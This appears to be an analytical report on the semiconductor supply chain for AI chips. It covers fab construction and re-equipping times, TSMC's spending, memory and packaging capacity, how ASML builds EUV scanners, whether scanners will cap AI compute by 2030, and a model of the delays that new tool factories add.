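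The relevant endpoint for Davidson's hardware delay is the first sale. Fabs in Taiwan took an average of 21 months to build in the 2010s. Finishing the first AI chips takes about four more months, and permits might take another five, for a total of 2.5 years, which matches the conservative value in his model. Using the American average instead gives at least three years. So 2.5 years is reasonable for the first chips from a new East Asian fab, but too low for a large supply.

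The five to seven years in the last row of the table come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where Wei was describing A14, the process that follows 2 nm. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Normally, a foundry can build the fab while it develops the process, so little construction remains once the research is done. After a sudden, unplanned advance, no fab would be ready, and the full construction time would add to the hardware delay.

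### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with plans to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began on schedule and the first tools arrived in December 2022, but in July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025. It said it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the tools, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. This was 10 to 14 months longer than McKinsey's range for East Asia.

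The biggest problem came after much of the building was up. Volume production began nearly two years after the first tools arrived.

The second fab is taking longer overall. TSMC had started work on it by December 2022 and planned to begin production in 2026. In January 2024, it moved the date to 2027 or 2028 and said its plans for the fab depended partly on customers and American subsidies. Volume production is now due in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That would be more than four and a half years after work began. Some of this time was a commercial choice, so the total is weak evidence of how fast TSMC could have built the fab.

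Tool installation seems to be going faster. TSMC was moving tools into the second fab in October 2026, so it expects this stage to take about a year, compared with almost two years at the first fab. Wei said in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was much more confident than a year earlier.

The third fab may be faster still. Construction began in April 2025, and TSMC originally expected production by the end of the decade. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), a Taiwanese magazine article on TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the fab could contribute from 2028 at the earliest. If it starts production that year, it will have taken 33 to 44 months. The low end would be close to McKinsey's range for East Asia, but this is only a schedule, and the schedules for both earlier fabs slipped.

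Other companies have fallen behind schedule in the United States. TrendForce reported that Intel had delayed its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026 and that Samsung had postponed its Texas plant to 2025.

This record makes the timetable look optimistic for Terafab, a fab project that Elon Musk is developing with his companies Tesla and SpaceX. Observer reports that he is aiming for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Musk had announced the project by April 2026, so he is allowing at most about 33 months from announcement to volume production, which would match experienced companies in East Asia. Wei responded to the plan in April by saying that there are "no shortcuts", and Musk has acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the dates.

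### Expanding or re-equipping an existing site

TSMC can add capacity much faster in Taiwan, where it already has land, utilities, trained staff and experience with the process. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan in October 2026, with production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Another 3 nm fab in Tainan, which TSMC announced in April 2026, should start production in the first half of 2027. Some of the preparation or construction for these fabs probably began before the announcements, so their full building times are longer.

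Re-equipping an existing fab is quicker because the company doesn't have to build the shell or do most of the cleanroom work. It still has to install and qualify the tools, which takes 9 to 18 months (see the first table). This can take less time if the old and new processes share many tools, or more if contractors have to strip the room and replace its pipes.

TSMC is now converting 5 nm tools in Tainan to make 3 nm chips. Revenue gives a rough idea of the effect. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the 3 nm share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% to 33%, while the 5 nm share fell from 36% to 28%. Total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. Revenue from 3 nm therefore grew by about 70% before any of TSMC's new 3 nm fabs had opened, while revenue from 5 nm hardly changed.

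Wafer output grew by less than the 70% that revenue rose within six months. Prices may have risen, and phone orders were seasonally weak in the first quarter. TSMC had also planned part of the growth well in advance, unlike the extra 5–10% that Patel says it could offer Google at short notice. Still, such a large rise in revenue is hard to explain unless TSMC also got more 3 nm wafers from its existing buildings.

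The main limit on re-equipping is floor space. Every 5 nm tool that TSMC converts is one fewer for making chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell. TSMC can convert each room only once for a given process, and it must stop some production while it does so.

Permits can also slow this work. VerWey describes an Intel fab in Aloha, Oregon, where regulators approved changes in advance as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed limit. Intel then saved hundreds of business days by making 150 to 200 changes to its equipment and processes without applying for a new permit each time.

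### Memory and packaging plants

AI chips also depend on memory fabs and packaging plants. Memory fabs take about as long to build as logic fabs because they also need cleanrooms and long, complex processes. SK Hynix, for example, started work on its M15X memory fab in South Korea in spring 2024 and opened the cleanroom about eighteen months later, but still had to install and qualify the tools.

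In the United States, memory companies have also waited a long time to start building. Micron announced a large memory fab in New York in 2022 and didn't break ground until January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* lists it among the projects delayed by environmental reviews and local protests, along with SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory plant in Indiana and Amkor's chip-packaging plant in Arizona.

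Packaging plants are simpler than fabs. The wiring in a package is much coarser than in a processor, so the plant needs a less demanding cleanroom and no EUV scanners. Amkor planned to spend about $2 billion on a packaging plant in Arizona, compared with $10–25 billion for a cutting-edge fab. Companies can also reuse buildings from other industries. In August 2024, TSMC bought a display factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux and planned to start packaging there about a year later. This flexibility helps explain how TSMC could raise its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years.

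Packaging was still in short supply in July 2026, when Wei said TSMC's capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel because customers who used it could buy more of TSMC's wafers. In October, TSMC reported that demand for CoWoS, its main packaging technology for AI chips, remained strong.

Packages are also getting bigger. According to 周, TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times the largest area that a scanner can expose at once, and it plans to introduce ones 14 times that area in 2028. Each of these would need about 2.5 times as much packaging area, so TSMC would have to expand its packaging plants by that factor to keep producing the same number. But each package would contain more compute, so the supply of compute would suffer less than the supply of packages.

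Memory may stay scarce for longer. Reuters reported in August 2026 that SK Hynix's chief executive expected memory to be in short supply through 2030. Memory makers' high profits suggest that the shortage is severe. On TSMC's July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 86%. TSMC's gross margin was about 68%.

SK Hynix gains from high prices, and customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts, so there is reason for some caution about the forecast. The forecast shortage would also last longer than it takes to build a fab. On McKinsey's figures, an East Asian fab that starts construction in late 2026 could reach volume production in the first half or summer of 2029. If memory is still short at the end of 2030, either companies will have started too few fabs or demand will have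 grown faster than the new fabs could supply. Memory companies have reason to be careful about building, since past building booms ended in gluts and heavy losses.

### TSMC's spending and its cleanrooms

TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is nearly twice its average annual capital spending over the previous three years, which totaled $101 billion. In July, the company raised the budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it kept that range in October. Between 70% and 80% is for advanced processes, and 10–20% is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

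TSMC has spent more slowly than its budget suggests. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports spending of $40.6 billion for the first nine months. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, TSMC would have to spend about $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Payments for buildings and tools often come in large amounts, so the slower spending doesn't necessarily mean that projects are late.

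Analysts expect the rise to continue. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, cites an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC hasn't given a figure for that year. It has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. In July, it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. Wei expects the new money to pay for at least four more plants, but he gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market.

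Most of this spending can't relieve the shortage quickly, because TSMC has no spare cleanroom space for more 3 nm tools. On the April call, Wei said that TSMC had to build cleanrooms and buy tools faster, and that he expected supply to stay very tight in 2027.

There is a good argument for building cleanrooms early. The shell costs less than half as much as the whole fab, and a company with an empty cleanroom can start installing tools when orders arrive, which could save more than a year. But if the orders don't come, the company has spent billions of dollars on an empty building.

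Wei explained in July why TSMC is careful about such bets. He believes each customer gives an honest forecast, but customers are ambitious and their combined forecasts are too high. TSMC therefore also checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. None of the construction figures include the delay this caution adds, because they measure only the time after a company has decided to build.

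Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said on the same call that he saw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans, because TSMC works with tool suppliers well in advance to prepare capacity. His assurance applies to the fabs the company has already planned, but not to a sudden decision to build many more.

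## How are the machines for fabs made, and how fast can their output grow?

ASML, the only company that sells EUV scanners, is the tool maker most likely to hold up new fabs. In July 2026, TSMC expected to get all the tools it needed, but in October ASML said it would not be able to fully meet customer demand in 2027 or 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). ASML expects to ship about 65 of its main EUV scanners in 2026 and 85 in 2027, and it is trying to reach 110 or more in 2028, all from its existing buildings. Its next factory won't open until 2029.

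### What is inside an EUV scanner

A scanner projects a pattern from a plate called a mask or reticle. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. The most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light, while EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it |
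|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Fires pulses at drops of tin | Trumpf, in Germany |
| Light source | Releases the tin and collects the EUV light | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego |
| Mirrors | Carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer | Zeiss, in Germany |
| Reticle stage | Holds and moves the mask | ASML, in Connecticut |
| Wafer stage | Holds and moves the wafer | ASML, in the Netherlands |

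The source releases tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. According to Patel, a first laser pulse spreads each drop out, a second gives it the right shape, and a third, much stronger pulse heats it until it gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror collects this light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

Zeiss coats its mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even a nearly perfect mirror of this kind reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. ASML has therefore worked for years on brighter sources, which let the scanner expose each wafer faster.

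Patel, speaking from memory, says each scanner has about 18 mirrors, so Zeiss would have to make nearly 1,200 a year for 65 scanners. He calls the work "quite artisanal", since a company that makes so few of a part can't automate production as a car supplier would. A slight error in a mirror's curve or coating can spoil every chip the scanner prints.

The two stages move the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while the light sweeps across an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. They then shift to the next area and repeat, dozens of times per wafer. Patel recalls that the stages accelerate at about 9 g. ASML's current model can expose 230 wafers an hour, or one about every 16 seconds. Each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nm, so most of the moving parts must be accurate to less than 1 nm.

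ASML sells two kinds of EUV scanner, the standard low-NA kind and the high-NA kind. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the mirrors can gather. High-NA scanners gather a wider cone and print finer patterns, but few companies use them yet, and ASML expects to ship four or five in 2026. Samsung plans to start using them in volume production in 2028 and TSMC in 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Nearly all the chips of the next few years will therefore depend on low-NA scanners, and the production figures below are for these unless stated otherwise.

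### From modules to a working machine

ASML assembles the finished modules into a scanner near Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, and tests it. Technicians then take it apart, send it to the customer on several planes, put it back together in the fab and test it again. Patel says the process takes many months.

A large part of that time is spent in what ASML calls a cabin, a clean bay in which technicians assemble and test a single scanner. The number of cabins and the time each scanner occupies one set a limit on yearly output:

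scanners per year = cabins × 12 / months per scanner

In an invented example, a factory has 32 cabins and each scanner needs one for six months, so the factory can make 64 scanners a year. Freeing six more cabins raises output to 76. Also cutting the time per scanner to four months raises it to 114, with no new building. ASML is using both methods. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July earnings call, quotes chief financial officer Roger Dassen as saying that prototypes and research machines were occupying some of the cabins. ASML was looking for another place to put them and was also trying to shorten assembly.

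More shifts can help in the same way if cabins stand idle at night. They help less when a scanner is waiting for a part or going through a long automatic test, and they require more trained workers.

A customer that orders today has to wait much longer than the machine takes to assemble. In a video interview that ASML (2026) published in July, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the company had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. A new customer without a reservation therefore probably faced a wait of at least 18 months for delivery, and longer before the machine was working.

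### What ASML has delivered

ASML's output of EUV scanners tripled between 2018 and 2023, then fell. The table counts the scanners on which ASML booked revenue each year, which can differ from the number it shipped. In 2022, for example, it shipped more than 50 but booked revenue on some only in 2023, after customers had finished testing them.

| Year | EUV scanners sold |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 |
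| 2019 | 26 |
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44, including two High-NA |
| 2025 | 44, plus a few High-NA |

These add up to about 300 scanners, the top of the range of 250 to 300 that Patel gives for the number in use.

The fall after 2023 matters because ASML had prepared to make far more scanners. In November 2022, it told investors it aimed to be able to make 90 low-NA EUV scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. The orders didn't come, so it sold about half that number in 2025, and it will still be about a quarter short in 2026. Dassen said in July 2026 that ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the items that take longest to obtain and were now getting as much as possible out of them.

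ASML's current surge is poor evidence of how fast it can grow without years of preparation. Going from 44 scanners in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would be growth of 36% a year, but the company had been preparing since at least 2022 to make 90, so only the last 20 go beyond its earlier plan.

ASML's forecasts show how late the demand became visible. In October 2025, ASML (2025) promised only that its 2026 sales would not be lower than its 2025 sales. In January 2026, ASML (2026) reported 2025 sales of €32.7 billion and forecast at least €34 billion for 2026. By October 2026, the forecast was €44–45 billion. ASML also raised its plans for EUV scanners.

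| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | at least 60 | at least 80 | none given |
| July 2026 | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| October 2026 | about 65 | about 85 | 110, and perhaps a dozen more |

The April numbers come from MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) planned to add 30% to capacity in 2027 and said it was investigating another 30% for 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports the possible extra dozen. ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year, so the forecast for 2026 looks safe.

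ASML doesn't publish how many EUV scanners its customers have on order. When an analyst asked in July how much of the 2028 figure customers had already ordered, Dassen declined to say, but made clear it was less than 110. He said that for many years ASML hadn't had significant orders two years ahead.

### Orders, space, mirrors and staff

Until mid-2026, orders were the main limit on output. Fouquet told analysts in July that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, although customers kept revising their requests. Dassen said the figure of 85 scanners for 2027 balanced what customers wanted against what ASML was asking of its suppliers, and he left open whether ASML could make more.

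A wrong demand forecast set back ASML's DUV business by about half a year. Chipmakers need many of its immersion scanners, a kind of DUV scanner that prints through a thin layer of water, for the layers of an advanced chip that don't require EUV. In 2025, ASML told Zeiss to prepare optics for far fewer of these machines than customers turned out to want, so sales were weak in the first half of 2026. ASML and its suppliers then raised output again, and ASML now expects to ship about 130 in 2026, about as many as in 2025. They still had the factories, machines and trained staff, so this recovery is little evidence of how long Zeiss would need to exceed its previous peak.

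Orders no longer limit ASML's output for 2027 and 2028. In April, Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck of the chip industry "by all possible means", but six months later he acknowledged that supply would fall short. Customers might be ordering more than they need for fear of missing out, as they have in past shortages. However, ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, which makes the orders more credible than a forecast. ASML is refusing orders for 2029 and 2030 for now because it doesn't want to sell everything to the first customers who ask.

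ASML can keep raising output within its existing floor space until about 2028. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Fouquet said that both 30% increases were possible within the existing cleanrooms. ASML hopes to add a dozen or so scanners on top of these increases, but that would be a gain of only about 11%, which suggests that the easy improvements are running out.

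For larger increases, ASML needs the new site in Eindhoven. It signed a letter of intent with the city in April 2024, broke ground in September 2026 and expects to complete the first phase in 2029. If it keeps to this schedule, construction will take about two and a half to three years, and the first extra capacity will come about five years after the letter of intent. Planning and permits took up part of the time before groundbreaking, and weak orders in 2024 and 2025 gave ASML little reason to hurry. ASML will also need time to build scanners in the new cleanrooms after they open, so most of the extra output will probably come in 2030 or later.

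Mirrors are the most disputed of the possible limits. Patel argues that Zeiss has not tried to expand enough for AI, because it regards growth from 60 to 100 scanners a year as a lot when the industry may need a couple of hundred. Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. He knows the supply chain better than Patel does, and he was already admitting a shortage, so he had little reason to shield Zeiss from blame. ASML also owns 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business and has helped pay for its expansion. But Fouquet was talking about the output ASML plans for the next two years. If ASML wanted to double its output again after 2028, Zeiss might well need new buildings and polishing machines.

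A shortage of optics can stop production of a scanner. ASML's older NXE:3600D uses a particular set of Zeiss optics, and Dassen said that ASML would use up the last of these in 2026. The industry loses nothing, because customers can buy the newer and faster NXE:3800E, but ASML can't bring an old model back on short notice, even if a customer would take one.

It is harder to measure how much a lack of skilled staff limits output. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the EUV optics, all highly specialised. That may be too low, since Zeiss's semiconductor business employs several thousand people, but his point about training applies to a larger workforce too. ASML also needs more technicians to install scanners in its customers' fabs, and Fouquet said in July that the company was expanding its teams. No one at ASML has named staff as the main limit.

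### Getting more wafers from each scanner

ASML can increase the world's EUV capacity by making faster machines as well as by making more of them. In early 2027, it plans to introduce the NXE:3800F, which is rated at 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the 3800E's 230. Tom's Hardware calculates that one such scanner could make 21,600 more exposures a month than its predecessor. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, about twice as powerful as those in present machines, and expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031. Going from 230 to 330 in five years would be an increase of 7.5% a year.

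The wafer capacity ASML ships each year will also grow faster than the number of scanners, because newer models process wafers faster. Dassen said that the scanners ASML ships in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those of 2026, although their number will rise by only 30%. Part of the reason is that ASML was still shipping some of the slower 3600Ds in 2026. The gain from phasing out the 3600D comes only once, and later gains from faster models will be smaller.

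Upgrades to scanners already in fabs are the quickest source of capacity. Many are mainly software, so the fab only has to stop the machine briefly and the gain is immediate. Fouquet said ASML offers upgrades for every version of its EUV and immersion scanners and that customers were asking for more. With about 300 EUV scanners in use, an upgrade that made each 5% faster would add as much capacity as 15 new ones, nearly a quarter of what ASML makes in a year.

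ASML reported €8.2 billion in 2025 revenue from its business with installed machines, which includes service and upgrades, and expects that revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026. Upgrades appeal especially to companies such as TSMC that have no free cleanroom space for new scanners.

A faster scanner increases a fab's output only if the other tools can keep up. If scanners are the slowest part of a line and become 13% faster, etchers or inspection tools may become the new limit after the line's output has risen by only 5%. Fabs try to run their scanners constantly because they are so expensive, so the other tools often have some spare capacity, but it is limited.

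### Makers of other tools

Etch and deposition tools are easier to make in larger numbers. A typical one has several similar chambers around a robot that moves the wafers. In each chamber, gases or plasma remove material from the wafer or add a thin film to it. The tools need precise control of temperature, pressure and gas flow, but none of their parts is as hard to make as an EUV mirror. To expand, a tool maker needs a clean building, trained assemblers and more pumps, valves, power supplies and ceramic parts. Most of these parts have several suppliers.

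Lam Research and Tokyo Electron have expanded on shorter schedules than the five years ASML is likely to need in Eindhoven. Lam announced a large plant in Penang, Malaysia, in February 2020 and opened it about 18 months later, in August 2021, during the pandemic. Tokyo Electron started construction of a building for etch tools in Miyagi, Japan, in 2025 and planned to finish it in 2027. The difference from ASML may be smaller than these dates suggest, because both companies had probably done some planning before their announcements.

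Competition also helps, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron all make both kinds of tool, and a chipmaker that can't get enough machines from one can buy from another. Switching can take many months, since engineers have to adjust the recipe to the new machine and prove that the chips still work. For a new fab, they can plan this in advance.

Inspection tools come somewhere between these and scanners. KLA, an American company, is the largest maker, and its best machines contain precise optics and bright light sources. ASML, Applied Materials and others also sell inspection or measuring tools. Lasertec, a Japanese company, is the only supplier of machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light. Fabs need far fewer mask inspection machines than scanners, so Lasertec would have to fall far behind demand before it delayed the industry.

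Chipmakers can also substitute one kind of tool for another to some extent. For example, 7 nm fabs can print a layer without EUV by multi-patterning, which means printing it in several passes with extra etching and deposition between them. Fouquet said that makers of DRAM, the kind of memory used in AI servers, were replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because this costs less. In a severe shortage of EUV scanners, they could reverse some of these changes, but they would then need more cleanroom space per wafer and more immersion scanners, which ASML also makes. ASML plans to increase its output of immersion scanners by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, which would bring output to about 220 a year.

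### Will ASML be the main limit on AI compute by 2030?

Patel thinks that by 2028 or 2029, ASML will limit the growth of AI compute more than anyone else in the supply chain. His argument starts with the number of EUV exposures, or passes, that it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems:

- 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, each with about 20 EUV layers, need 1.1 million passes.
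- 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM bring the total to about 2 million.

Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. It can then make 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt a year requires 2,000,000 passes, so it takes 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

The number for memory is plausible. If each 5 nm wafer has about 14 EUV layers, the DRAM wafers account for roughly 800,000 passes, or nearly five per wafer. This is consistent with recent generations of DRAM, which use only a handful of EUV layers.

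Patel expected yearly scanner output to rise from 70 in 2026 to a little over 100 by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700 in use. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, these could supply chips for 200 gigawatts a year if fabs used all of them for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that supply. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together, these come to more than 250 gigawatts a year, which exceeds the supply even before counting chips for phones, PCs or other companies.

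ASML now hopes to make 110 or more scanners in 2028, two years before he expected it to pass 100. If output stays at 110 in 2029 and 2030, about 780 scanners will be in use by the end of 2030, enough for about 220 gigawatts a year on his assumptions. This is close to his forecast because the scanners already in use make up so much of the total.

His assumption of 75 wafers an hour matters more, because it is less than a third of the rated speed of ASML's current model. The table shows the results for other speeds.

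| Wafers per hour | Scanners per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year added by 110 new scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | 33 |
| 115 (half of the 3800E's rating) | 2.2 | 50 |
| 230 (the 3800E's full rating) | 1.1 | 100 |

The full rating is certainly too optimistic. ASML measures it with a standard dose of light, but difficult layers need a larger dose, which takes longer. Scanners also lose time waiting for wafers, running test wafers and repeating failed exposures. Patel's 75 may be about right for the mix of old and new machines in use today, but he said he was ignoring improvements in speed for simplicity. For the scanners that ASML will ship in 2027 and 2028, two to three per gigawatt seems more likely than 3.5.

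Newer generations of logic and DRAM have more EUV layers, which will use up some of this gain. If a gigawatt came to need 2.5 million passes instead of 2 million, it would take 25% more scanners.

Patel's price of $300–400 million per scanner is also somewhat high for now. ASML took in about $4.6 billion for 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter, or about $270 million each. The lower price strengthens his point about money. He puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, and the scanners needed to make its chips would cost only about 2% as much. AI companies could easily afford to pay several times the present price if that got them more machines.

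According to Patel, supply doesn't respond because each company in the chain doubts the one above it. When OpenAI and Anthropic say they need a certain amount, Nvidia plans for a bit less, TSMC for less again, and ASML and Zeiss for less still. If four companies in a row each prepare for 10% less than their customer asks for, the last one prepares for only 66% of the original demand. ASML's experience fits this explanation well. A year before it announced a shortage, it was promising only that sales wouldn't fall.

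Patel's research firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and he gave most of these numbers from memory. But the best evidence for his view now comes from ASML. Han Dieperink of the investment firm Aureus, an ASML shareholder, also told Khaleej Times that ASML "is now the bottleneck".

The best contrary evidence is that TSMC said in July it saw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. But TSMC is ASML's top customer and orders early, so it may get everything it needs while others go short. Memory makers and newcomers such as Musk's Terafab would be at greater risk. A memory shortage would still limit AI compute, but less than a scanner shortage that hit every fab equally.

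Other shortages could also limit chipmakers before scanners do. In 2026, a lack of cleanroom space held them back more than a lack of scanners did, which is one reason they bought so many upgrades. Demand for new scanners will rise as more cleanrooms open in 2027 and 2028. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, sees other possible limits in the supply of power for data centres and in doubts about how AI companies will finance their spending. If either slowed the construction of data centres, fabs would need fewer scanners, and ASML's shortage could end before its new factory opened.

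On a rough calculation, AI could need all EUV capacity by 2030 if demand holds up. The United States is adding about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, this would keep about 70 of the 300 scanners busy, or 23%. The number of scanners in use will grow by 22–24% a year through 2028, and this calculation assumes that faster machines bring the growth in EUV capacity to 25%. If the number of wafers for AI keeps growing by 80% a year, as it has since 2022 on one projection, AI's share of EUV capacity would multiply by 1.44 each year, reaching about a third in 2027, half in 2028, 70% in 2029 and 100% in 2030.

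This estimate agrees with Patel's date. It leaves out data centres in other countries, which would bring the limit closer, but it also counts all American capacity as AI capacity, which makes the limit look closer than it is. The result depends little on the speed of the scanners. If EUV capacity grew by 35% a year instead of 25%, AI would use all of it about a year later. Slower growth in AI demand would make a larger difference. If demand grew by 50% a year, AI would still be using less than half of the world's EUV capacity in 2029.

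## How much delay do new tool factories add?

If a surge in demand for AI chips forced tool makers to build new factories, a new fab would probably take about nine months longer to reach full output (four years and nine months instead of four years). This estimate is rough, and plausible inputs give delays from zero to more than two and a half years. The delay is much shorter than the time it takes to build a tool factory because most of that work can happen during the fab's construction.

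### Why a surge hits tool makers harder than fabs

Fabs keep their tools for many years, so tool makers depend mainly on fabs that are expanding. The number of tools the industry needs in a year is:

tools needed = tools already installed × growth rate + replacements

Suppose fabs have 300 scanners, which is close to the real number of EUV scanners, and none of them wear out.

| Growth of fab capacity in a year | New scanners needed | Compared with 14% growth |
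|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42 | 1x |
| 30% | 90 | about 2x |
| 100% | 300 | about 7x |

Fabs would need seven times as many new scanners to double their capacity in a year as they need to grow it by 14%. Demand for machines depends on how fast production is growing, so it swings much more than production does, which economists call the accelerator effect.

Replacements reduce the effect a little. If fabs also replaced 15 scanners a year, they would need 57 in a year of 14% growth and 315 in a year of doubling, or 5.5 times as many. Faster scanners also reduce it. If each new scanner did 20% more work than an old one, 250 would be enough to double capacity.

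ASML's recent plans are a milder example. The 44 EUV scanners it sold in 2025 increased the number in use by about 17%, and the 110 it hopes to make in 2028 would increase that number by about 24%. ASML has to multiply its annual output by 2.5 to raise the growth rate of scanners in use by seven percentage points.

Parts suppliers can face an even larger jump in the equipment they need to buy. For example, a mirror maker might need one polishing machine for each scanner its customer builds in a year. Suppose it has 42 machines and normally adds 14%, or about six, each year. To supply 300 scanners a year, it would have to buy 258 machines at once, more than forty times the usual number.

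A surge also leaves tool makers with excess capacity when it ends. Once fabs have 600 scanners, growth of 14% requires only 84 new ones the next year. A tool maker that had expanded to make 300 a year would then have more than two-thirds of its capacity unused.

### When the waits add up and when they overlap

A new fab needs a building and tools, and a tool maker needs a plant and parts. Some of this work has to happen in order, and some of it can happen at the same time. The total is:

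total time = max(S, max(P, Q + O) + B) + R

Here "max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets. The times in the table are illustrative round numbers.

| Letter | Step | Years |
|---|---|---|
| S | Putting up the fab's shell | 2 |
| P | Building the tool maker's assembly plant | 2 |
| Q | Building a parts supplier's plant | 2 |
| O | Making the parts | 1 |
| B | Building the tool from its parts | 1 |
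| R | Installing the tools and ramping up production | 1 |

The parts supplier has to finish its plant before it can make the parts, so the parts take Q + O. The tool maker can build its assembly plant in the meantime, so it can start building the tool after the longer of P and Q + O. Building the tool then takes B. The fab's shell can go up during all of this. Installation and the ramp need both the shell and the tools, so they have to wait for whichever takes longer. If the supplier or the tool maker already has a plant with enough room, its construction time (Q or P) is zero.

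| What companies have to build | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The fab only | max(2, max(0, 0 + 1) + 1) + 1 | 3 years |
| The fab and an assembly plant | max(2, max(2, 0 + 1) + 1) + 1 | 4 years |
| The fab, an assembly plant and a parts plant | max(2, max(2, 2 + 1) + 1) + 1 | 5 years |

Each new plant takes two years to build but adds only one year to the total. Doing all six steps one after another would take nine years, so overlapping them saves four. The tool maker's new assembly plant adds no further delay if the parts supplier also has to build, because the assembly plant will be finished a year before the parts arrive. A single supplier without spare capacity can therefore cause the whole two-year delay, even if every tool maker has plenty.

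These estimates assume that everyone starts on the same day. But a tool maker may wait to see whether the surge is real, and its suppliers may wait for the tool maker. If the tool maker starts its plant a year after the fab company breaks ground, and the parts supplier starts a year after that, the total rises from five years to seven. Once tools are the slowest part of the project, each month the slowest supplier waits adds a month to the total.

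### Which step matters most

The next table replaces the round numbers with rough industry ranges, in months. The last two columns give the extra delay from new tool factories when one step takes its shortest or longest time and the other steps keep their middle values.

| Step | Range | Middle value | Extra delay at the short end | Extra delay at the long end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: fab building | 15–36 | 24 | 18 | 0 |
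| P: assembly plant | 18–36 | 24 | 6 | 21 |
| Q: parts plant | 12–18 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| O: making the parts | 4–10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| B: building the tool | 3–12 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| R: installation and ramp | 12–36 | 24 | 9 | 9 |

The fab times are based on the construction stages and TSMC's statements about its ramps, with some allowance for permits. Lam Research's 18 months in Malaysia and ASML's schedule in Eindhoven are the two ends of the range for an assembly plant. The time to build a tool comes from Semiconductor Engineering, which gives a traditional wait of three to six months for most 300 mm wafer tools and a year or more for EUV scanners.

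The times for parts come from the South Korean newspaper ETNews. iXBT's *Мир уперся в трехлетнюю очередь за компонентами для фабрик чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of ETNews's reporting, says suppliers need 12 to 18 months to start a new production line. CNews's *Заказанного три года ждут* (2026) adds that parts for deposition tools now take up to ten months to arrive, compared with four before the shortage. Part of those ten months is spent waiting in line, so manufacturing itself probably takes closer to four.

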